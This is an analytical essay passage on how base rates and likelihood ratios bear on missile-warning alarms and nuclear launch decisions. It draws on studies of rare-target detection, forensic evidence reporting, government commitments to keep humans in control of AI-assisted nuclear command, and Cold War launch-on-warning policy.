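A criterion that moves too little can greatly increase the number of false alarms. If a faint signal raises the average reading by one standard deviation, an observer who uses a criterion of 3 instead of the best one, 9, will have about 16 times as many false alarms but also catch about six times as many signals.

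When people learn from experience that a target is rare, they often miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in X-rayed bags:

| Share of images containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Requiring stronger evidence for a rare target can be reasonable because it reduces false alarms, but it suits tasks in which a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad. Volunteers who rarely found anything also tended to stop looking sooner, which no rule of probability justifies.

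### From the laboratory to the warning centre

Radiologists, like volunteers, miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to the normal work of a screening clinic, where fewer than 1 percent of patients have cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent in a separate session in which half the cases had cancer.

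This result can be reconciled with an earlier experiment. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2 to 28 percent and found no significant change in radiologists' accuracy. It measured how well they could tell normal images from abnormal ones, regardless of the criterion they used to call an image abnormal. Radiologists may do this equally well at every prevalence and still report fewer cancers when cancers are rare.

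No published experiment appears to have tested how missile-warning crews adjust for a change in the base rate. Crews have checklists, colleagues and direct lines to other command centres, which should catch some individual errors. They also don't search cluttered pictures for hours the way Wolfe's volunteers did, because software picks out most events for them. The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often a crew would miss an attack.

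Crews probably have the same difficulty adjusting. A crew learns from experience that every alarm is false, and in a crisis it hears from a briefing that the risk has risen. If officers respond as the laboratory subjects did, they will give too much weight to their experience and too little to the briefing. Simulators may have the opposite effect by making attacks seem common, as Blair's experience in the 1973 alert suggests.

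Feedback could correct these habits, but missile crews get it only from false alarms because they have never had a real attack. Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn within a day whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that forecasters' probabilities matched the observed frequencies well.

Airport authorities give screeners practice by inserting artificial images of weapons into real X-rays. A missile-warning centre could not safely copy this on its live displays, as NORAD's November 1979 accident with a test scenario showed. Crews can practise on separate equipment, but they would know the attacks were simulated.

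### How forensic science separates evidence from the prior

Courts have a similar problem. A DNA expert can say how strongly the DNA evidence supports the claim that the defendant left a sample, but the probability of that claim also depends on alibis, motives and witnesses. Many forensic scientists therefore report only a likelihood ratio, as the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) recommends. An expert might report that the findings are a thousand times more probable if the defendant left the sample than if an unrelated person did. The court then sets the prior from the other evidence.

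On the guideline's example verbal scale, a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100 gives "moderate support". For evidence with a ratio of 99, which falls in that range, a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events would output a 99 percent probability of attack.

Separating the two judgements also keeps expectations from affecting how experts read the evidence. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match several years earlier, but said that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original judgement. Five examiners are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the crew of the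 Vincennes made a similar error when it reported a climbing airliner as descending. A warning crew should therefore record its assessment of the sensor data before it sees the current prior.

Warning officers cannot avoid knowing that a crisis is under way, and some context is useful to them. They should be told about a planned space launch, for example, because it directly affects how they should interpret a launch signal. They do not need a political estimate of the adversary's intentions.

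### Speaker recognition at any prior

Engineers can design software to keep the evidence separate from the prior, as in speaker recognition, which compares two recordings to judge whether the same person is speaking. A bank checking a customer's identity has a high prior that the caller is genuine, while an investigator searching thousands of recordings for one suspect has a very low prior for each recording. Both can use the same software without retraining it if it reports a likelihood ratio.

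Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection*, developed a score for testing such software across many priors at once. Writing LR for the reported likelihood ratio,

score = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) when the speakers match + average of log₂(1 + LR) when they differ]

A perfect system scores 0, while one that always outputs a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. Because the score averages each kind of case separately, it does not depend on how many matching pairs the testers included.

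The same test would expose an overconfident missile detector. A detector might report a ratio of 99 for 99 percent of attacks and 1/99 for the rest, and a ratio of 1/99 for 99 percent of harmless events and 99 for the rest. It would score 0.08. If engineers changed the ratios to 9,999 and 1/9,999 without reducing errors, the score would worsen to 0.13, although accuracy would remain 99 percent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested speaker-recognition systems for decades. In 2012 it required participants to submit the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and it scored the results at priors of one in 100 and one in 1,000. Those tests used real recordings of matching and non-matching speakers, whereas missile-warning engineers have only simulated attacks to test with.

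### Objections to reporting a ratio

Leaders may misunderstand a likelihood ratio. A president told that the evidence is 99 times more probable if there is an attack than if there is not could easily conclude that an attack is 99 times more probable than no attack, which is a 99 percent probability. Lawyers call this error the prosecutor's fallacy, and reporting a ratio is supposed to prevent it.

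Verbal descriptions of evidence can also mislead. *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence* (Martire et al., 2013) found that people sometimes treated an expert's statement of weak support for guilt as evidence of innocence. A commander who heard that a reading gave "weak support" for an attack might similarly feel reassured, even though the odds of one had risen.

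In *R v Adams* (1996), a defence expert showed the jury how to combine DNA evidence with the rest of the case using Bayes' rule. The English Court of Appeal thought this would confuse jurors and distract them from their proper task. A president might have a few minutes to decide rather than the days jurors have, so a warning system that reports a likelihood ratio has to multiply it by the prior odds for its users.

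There is a deeper objection to the idea that a ratio contains no prior. The probability of the evidence without an attack is an average over all the harmless events that could have caused it, so it depends on how common each one is:

P(E|no attack) = [sum over harmless classes of P(E|class) × share of that class among harmless events]

In the earlier example of a surge in missile exercises, attack-like readings rose from one in about 2,500 harmless events to one in about 300. The likelihood ratio therefore fell by a factor of 8.5, although no individual exercise looked different. A detector that still used the peacetime mix of harmless events would overstate the evidence by that factor, even if political leaders had set the prior probability of an attack perfectly. Keeping the harmless classes separate, as in the five-class detector, avoids this error.

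The other half of the ratio, the probability of the evidence given an attack, depends on which attacks engineers simulate. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that an expert's ratio reflects personal modelling choices and that decision makers should not simply adopt it as their own. They recommend showing how the ratio changes under a range of reasonable assumptions. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal likewise objected to a ratio for a shoe print because the data on how common such shoes were, though far better than the data on nuclear attacks, did not support a precise calculation.

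These objections are good reasons to report a range of ratios and name the model behind them, but weaker reasons to report a probability of attack, because that probability depends on the same modelling choices and also on a prior.

### A display for the 0.99 detector

When the detector outputs 0.99, a display could show the likelihood ratio of 99 and the probability of attack under each prior that officials had approved. In this invented example, an intelligence panel met at 06:00 and its estimates expire at 18:00. The counts refer to alarms with the same evidence.

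| Prior, per event | Who set it and when | Probability of attack | Real attacks among such alarms | Probability if radar also reports an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Engineers, at the last software release (peacetime fallback) | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Intelligence panel, lowest estimate, 06:00 today | 1% | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Intelligence panel, central estimate, 06:00 today | 9% | 1 in 11 | 91% |
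| 1 in 20 | Intelligence panel, highest estimate, 06:00 today | 84% | 5 in 6 | 99.8% |

The last column again assumes an independent radar report with a ratio of 99. If the radar detects 99 percent of attacks and gives false alarms for 1 percent of harmless events, a clear radar screen has a ratio of 1/99 once any missiles would be in view. This would exactly cancel the satellite evidence and return each probability to its prior. The display should show the crew when the radar could first detect missiles, so that a clear screen before then doesn't reassure anyone.

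Officials will probably find it easier to estimate a risk per week than a prior per event. If the panel estimated a 1 percent risk of attack in the coming week, and the system recorded 70 relevant events a week, the prior would be about one in 7,000 per event. A likelihood ratio of 99 would then raise the probability of attack to 1.4 percent. The software should make this conversion and show the number of events it used.

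A leader given a range of priors can choose whichever one supports a decision already made. Marking the central estimate before any alarm helps prevent this, as does recording who made each later change, when and why. Anyone who raised the prior after the alarm would also have to identify new information that did not come from the sensors. Otherwise the same alarm could be counted twice, once in the prior and once as evidence.

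Such a table may also be too much to absorb in an emergency, so the designers could show only the central estimate and the ends of the panel's range at first. They would need to test both versions on the officers and leaders who would use them, including some who had just been woken up. The experiments with doctors suggest that the column of counts may be the most useful part.

### Commitments on human control

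Governments have repeatedly committed to keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

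On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France have made a broader commitment that covers actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Both statements appear in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025). In the resolution, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this principle into practice.

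The resolution received 118 votes in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of those six had already made their own commitments to human control, so a vote against the resolution does not show that a government wants machines to decide. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

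Governments continued the discussion in 2026. In October an Indian representative told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the UN was also launching an initiative on military AI. The United States objected that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

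None of these commitments specifies who should choose a warning model's assumptions. The General Assembly comes closest by expressing concern about biases in training data and algorithm design, but it assigns nobody responsibility for correcting them. The US review and the British and French policy refer to actions that inform a decision, which could reasonably include setting a prior. The US–China statement covers only the decision itself, so a president could fully control that decision and still rely on a probability whose prior an engineer chose years earlier.

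*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning by Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament adviser, that governments will have to keep track of complex systems whose outputs depend heavily on data quality and context, as well as interpret other countries' intentions. Daryl Kimball, a US arms-control advocate, warned in July 2026 that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. His speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), quotes STRATCOM's commander, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was describing the analysis of large data streams, and it is unclear from the quotation whether any of those systems estimates the probability of an attack.

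A government could address the gap by publishing a policy of the kind the General Assembly requested, without revealing classified figures. The policy could require a named official to approve every prior in a nuclear warning system, displays to show who set the current prior and when it expires, and engineers to record the training prior and the assumed mixture of harmless events. Other governments could not easily verify compliance, but the country's own leaders would at least know whose judgement went into the displayed probability.

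## From the probability of attack to the decision to launch

A president who trusts the displayed probability of attack still has to decide whether it is high enough to justify a launch. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If the president instead rides out a real attack (absorbs it before deciding whether to retaliate), the country could lose part of its nuclear force and perhaps the leaders who could order its use.

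### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, after all the evidence, that the attack is real. Let L be the loss from launching on a false alarm, and G the gain from launching during a real attack compared with riding it out. If riding out counts as zero, the expected value of launching is

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In odds form, the odds of an attack have to exceed L/G.

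If L is a thousand times G, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 percent. The 0.99 detector's report has a likelihood ratio of 99, so it would justify a launch on its own only if the prior probability of attack exceeded 91 percent (odds of 1,000/99, or about 10 to 1). With an independent radar report that also has a ratio of 99, the prior would still have to exceed 9 percent.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, express the same rule as a test of the evidence. A country should act only if the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value:

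(L/G) × (1 − prior) / prior

If L is a thousand times G, the critical value is 999,000 for a prior of one in a thousand and 19,000 for a prior of one in twenty. The satellite and radar reports have a combined ratio of 9,801, which is too low in both cases.

Standley and his co-authors define the cost of a missed attack as the cost of not countering it, and estimate it from deaths in past wars. This approach would suit a defence that could prevent those deaths, but launching missiles does not stop warheads already in flight. Most of the deaths would occur with or without a launch, so they should not count towards G.

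### How survivable forces raise the threshold

G is mainly what a country would lose by waiting. An attack could destroy its missiles in their silos, and could kill its leaders or cut their communications before they could order retaliation.

Suppose the ability to retaliate is worth V, and a mistaken launch would be 100 times as bad as losing that ability. Suppose also that the silo missiles are worth only 1 percent of V, because submarines could hit most of the same targets later. The last two columns show the prior that would justify a launch.

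| Chance that the attack prevents all retaliation | L/G | Threshold | Prior needed, satellite report only | Prior needed, satellite and radar reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 51% |
| 20% | 481 | 99.8% | 83% | 5% |
| 90% | 111 | 99.1% | 53% | 1% |

In this example, the vulnerability of the command system matters much more than that of the silos. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) recommends making command and communications more survivable so that leaders have a credible option of riding out an attack. He thinks this would reduce the danger of accidental war without weakening deterrence, even if missiles stayed ready to launch.

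According to one document that Podvig cites, Soviet planners expected only about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those launchers could destroy 80 targets in the United States. They regarded this as enough, so they had little to gain by launching early.

A country's plans also affect its opponent's threshold. The long-standing US requirement for "damage limitation" calls for enough weapons to destroy most of an adversary's nuclear forces before they can launch. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. In the terms used here, the requirement raises their G and lowers their threshold. Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy, reportedly wants to emphasize the requirement less.

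### Waiting for radar

A president can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a satellite report has brought the probability of attack to 9 percent, and a radar detects 98 percent of attacks and gives a false report 2 percent of the time when there is no attack. A radar report of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of about 50, would raise the probability to 83 percent. A clear screen, with a ratio of about 0.02, would lower it to 0.2 percent. The radar would report an attack in about 11 percent of such alarms and show nothing in the rest.

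Neither result reaches a 99.9 percent threshold, so the radar would not change the decision to withhold a launch. It would matter if the threshold were lower. Suppose a severe crisis has raised the probability after the satellite report to 84 percent, and that L equals G, which strongly favours launching. The threshold is then 50 percent, and launching at once would be worth 0.68G on average. Waiting, and launching only if the radar reports an attack, would be worth 0.82G, because the radar would identify nearly all the false alarms. Waiting is better unless the delay would reduce G by more than about 17 percent.

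In 1985, Marsh estimated how much time a president would have after a second type of sensor confirmed an attack. The estimates allow for the time needed to carry out a launch order, which could be three minutes in good conditions or six if shock and confusion slowed people down.

| Attack | Confirmation after launch | President's time, 3 minutes to launch | President's time, 6 minutes to launch |
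|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 5.5–9.5 minutes | 17–21 minutes | 14–18 minutes |
| Submarine missiles from about 1,000 miles | 5.5–9.5 minutes | 0–3 minutes | None |

These figures still include some of the time officers would spend conferring. In a more detailed version, Marsh gives the president 20.5 minutes to act on an unconfirmed report of intercontinental missiles and 17.5 minutes after a slow confirmation. Waiting for confirmation would thus leave the president three minutes less to act, but no missiles would be lost if the order still went out in time.

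Waiting is much harder during a submarine attack, since confirmation might come only 2.5 minutes before impact. But Marsh describes bomber bases and command centres as the likely early targets, and commanders could protect bombers without launching any missiles. Command centres are harder to protect, and the best remedy is to have other centres that would survive.

### Actions short of a launch

The threshold formula works for any action if L and G are the loss and gain from that action. A precaution that involves little loss but would help greatly in a real attack has a very low threshold. The ratios below are invented.

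| Action | Loss if the alarm is false, compared with gain if it is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start the bombers' engines | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Send the bombers to holding positions | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Enable launch orders without giving one | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Launch missiles | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

At a 9 percent probability of attack, a commander should send the bombers up. If the radar then reported an attack, raising the probability to 83 percent, leaders could also enable launch orders. If it showed nothing, the bombers should return, but crews could keep the engines running.

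During the Cold War, the head of Strategic Air Command could send bombers to holding positions to wait for an order to attack or return. Missiles could not be called back after launch, and a 1960 US study expressed doubt that policy would ever permit launching such "irrecallable" weapons solely on information from a warning system, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The United States took its bombers off 15-minute alert in 1991 and unloaded their nuclear weapons, so this intermediate step would no longer be immediately available in a sudden crisis.

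The Soviet Union built a similar step into its missile launch procedure. In peacetime its command system physically could not carry out a launch order. Podvig explains that if a warning appeared valid, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command that enabled the communication channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack. Leaders could still decide not to retaliate, and might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

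Podvig writes that the threshold for the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high", because the command launched nothing. Waiting for explosions also gave leaders much better evidence. If the probability of attack was 9 percent and explosions had a likelihood ratio of a million, detecting them would raise the probability to 99.999 percent.

The preliminary command carried some risk, since it also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch on much the same conditions as Perimeter. Suppose the command secures a gain of G in a real attack but creates a one in 5,000 chance of a mistaken launch, which would mean a loss of 1,000G. The expected loss is 0.2G, so the threshold probability of attack for giving the command is 0.2/1.2, or 17 percent.

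An opponent may also mistake visible precautions for preparations to attack. Soviet mobile missile units, for example, reportedly had a "scatter-on-warning" policy, according to Ford. Suppose dispersal causes a loss of 1 unit and saves 100 in a real attack, which gives a threshold of 1 percent. If it also has a one in 1,000 chance of provoking a war that would cause a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss rises to 101 and the threshold to 50 percent. A government that considered only the direct loss from a precaution would take it far too readily.

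### Comparing launch policies

Governments have to choose a general launch policy before any alarm. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four policies for the United States: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond to a real attack because of a malfunction or damage to the forces. Their model includes the steps for authorising a launch and what they call a "very crude" analysis of how many forces would survive. They designed it to show what a country gains and risks when it gives up launch on impact for another policy.

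A hypothetical example shows how the base rate affects that choice. Suppose launch on warning would cut the chance of being unable to respond to an attack from 20 to 5 percent, but would add an average of one accidental launch every thousand years. If the risk of attack is also one in a thousand per year, the policy is worthwhile only if the ability to respond is worth more than 6.7 times the loss from an accidental launch. If the risk of attack is 1 percent per week, the ability to respond has to be worth only about 1/78 of that loss. A crisis therefore makes the case for launch on warning much stronger, unless it also makes accidental launches more likely.

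Marsh used NORAD's records to compare launch on warning, which follows a report from one kind of sensor, with launch under attack, which follows reports from two. She counted six false alarms in six years and concluded that under launch on warning, an accidental war could come after as little as one year on average. This is a lower bound on the time, since it assumes that the president would launch in response to every such alarm.

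For launch under attack, Marsh calculated the chance that a second false alarm would begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one false alarm a year, that chance is 27/525,600, or about 0.005 percent, which gives an average wait of more than 19,467 years for such a pair. She concluded that the president could be "virtually assured" of making the correct decision.

That conclusion depends on the two alarms being independent, and it leaves out the base rate. The table applies the rate form of Bayes' rule to her figure and to a case in which one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both kinds of sensor. Both calculations assume that the system would detect nearly any attack.

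| False alarms from both kinds of sensor | Probability of attack at 1 in 1,000 a year | Probability of attack at 1% a week |
|---|---|---|
| One in 19,467 years | 95% | 99.99% |
| One in 100 years | 9% | 98% |

Only one of the four results exceeds a threshold of 99.9 percent. That result assumes both a crisis and fully independent sensors, but in a crisis NORAD's rules could let intelligence reports replace a second sensor. Marsh's launch under attack would then be much like her launch on warning.

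### The case for launch under attack

Supporters of launch under attack argue that it makes an attack less likely, because the attacker would use up its own missiles to destroy empty silos. Harold Brown wrote in 1970 that it could make a Soviet strike on US missile fields "relatively risky and unattractive", and later, as defense secretary, he supported adding the option to the US war plan. The physicist Richard Garwin also saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence. In a 1979–80 article, he discussed it as a possible answer to the vulnerability of Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based force.

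This benefit comes from a lower base rate, so it is not included in G, which measures only what happens once an attack has begun. Suppose an announced policy of launching under attack cut the risk of attack from one in a thousand a year to one in two thousand. It would prevent an average of one attack every 2,000 years. Assuming a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the policy would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one mistaken launch in that time. If a false alarm from both kinds of sensor occurred every hundred years, leaders would have to launch in response to fewer than one in twenty of these alarms.

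William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, wrote in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that US missiles were under attack. He also questioned the gain from launching, because he expected the US missiles to hit silos that the Soviet Union had already emptied, and their explosions could destroy US missiles sent in a later wave. If Odom was right about the targets, G was very small and the threshold correspondingly high. He advised cancelling the option, but the government kept it.

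Paul Nitze, a veteran US official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, mainly because of false alarms. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, publicly criticised the policy. Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. A force that large would have ensured that enough missiles survived an attack, which also reduces G, but it would have been enormously expensive.

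A country can try to get the deterrent benefit of launch on warning without committing itself to launch. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, NSDD-13, stated that the United States would not irrevocably rely on launch on warning, but had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. Ford likewise distinguishes having the option from a policy of using it.

The distinction is sound, but having an option can affect what people do. Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown to add bombers and submarines to a planned response that had used only land-based missiles. A president facing an alarm would choose among plans that the military had spent years preparing and that crews like Blair's had rehearsed many times.

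### Declared policies and what the terms mean

Sources use the same terms for quite different policies:

| Source | Launch on warning | Launch under attack |
|---|---|---|
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Cold War | After detection and before the first warhead arrives | The same |
| Strategic Air Command, as Blair describes it | Not defined separately | After confirmation of an attack, but before massive destruction |
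| Marsh | One family of sensors, low confidence | Two families of sensors, high confidence |
| Podvig, on Soviet practice | On early-warning data alone | After nuclear explosions, while the attack continues |

The differences affect the probability of a mistake. Launching under attack in Podvig's sense requires nuclear explosions, which are very hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a launch in the Joint Chiefs' sense could rest entirely on sensor reports. A government's statement that it would launch under attack therefore gives little information unless it also specifies the evidence required.

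US officials have long refused to rule out launch on warning. George W. Bush warned as a presidential candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for US planning to rely less on launch under attack. Neither changed the missiles' ability to launch quickly, according to the National Security Archive.

The last formal US Nuclear Posture Review dates from 2022. Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* notes that the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 contains little detail on nuclear policy. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that Colby and STRATCOM's commander confirmed in August that declared policy would not change under the current review. The review is expected to recommend more options for limited nuclear use. Defense Daily's *Markey,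 Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on the review on 24 November.

Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable warning of ballistic missiles. In 2024 Russia extended the doctrine to cover a massive launch of "air and space attack means". According to the National Security Archive, President Putin's remarks in October 2018 also strongly suggest a policy of responding on warning. Blair argued that launch on warning had become central to the Soviet and later the Russian posture.

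Podvig doubts that an early launch is Russia's preferred option. He thinks Russia may intend the doctrine to make an attacker uncertain, and that the reasons the Soviet Union chose to wait still apply. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and detected missiles late. Satellites could independently confirm an attack but could not give leaders much more time. Podvig's argument is plausible, but the doctrine allows an early launch, and foreign governments cannot check which procedure Russia would follow.

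### Objections to the calculation

Nobody can state L and G with confidence. Standley and colleagues tried to measure the harm of war from historical deaths. A power law, a distribution with many small wars and a few enormous ones, fitted one set of data very well but implied an infinite average number of deaths. They replaced it with a log-gamma distribution, which also fitted well and had a finite average. No country in their data had lost more than ten million people in combat in a single war, so the estimate for a nuclear war depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

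A president does not need to know exactly how bad each outcome would be, however. At a 98 percent probability of attack, the odds are about 50 to 1, so launching is better only if a mistaken launch would be less than about 50 times as bad as losing whatever an early launch would save. If enough submarines would survive to retaliate, it is hard to see how anyone could think that loss would be even a fiftieth as bad as a mistaken launch.

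One moral objection is that G may not be positive. Once an attack has begun, deterrence has failed, and retaliation would kill huge numbers of people without saving those already under attack. Someone who believes retaliation would be wrong should set G at zero or below, and then no probability of attack justifies a launch. Others believe that striking the attacker's remaining forces could prevent further deaths, which would make G positive if those forces were still there to hit. The formula cannot resolve this disagreement, but it does show that certainty of an attack is not enough by itself to justify a launch.

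Leaders may also be unable to reason this way during an alarm. Marsh allowed time for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial", and a president might follow the advice of the most confident general. This is a good reason to do the calculation in advance and build the result into procedures, as the Soviet Union did by waiting for explosions. A Carter administration critique similarly argued that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, should not have to.

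The most technical objection is that a threshold of 99.9 percent seems to require a probability accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, which no warning system could provide. But a wide range of probabilities may still settle the decision. With priors from one in 10,000 to one in twenty, satellite and radar reports with a combined likelihood ratio of 9,801 give a probability of attack between 50 and 99.8 percent. The whole range is below 99.9 percent, so a president with survivable forces should wait whichever prior is correct. If vulnerable forces made L only ten times G, the threshold would fall to 91 percent, which is inside the range. The decision would then depend on a prior that nobody could establish in time.
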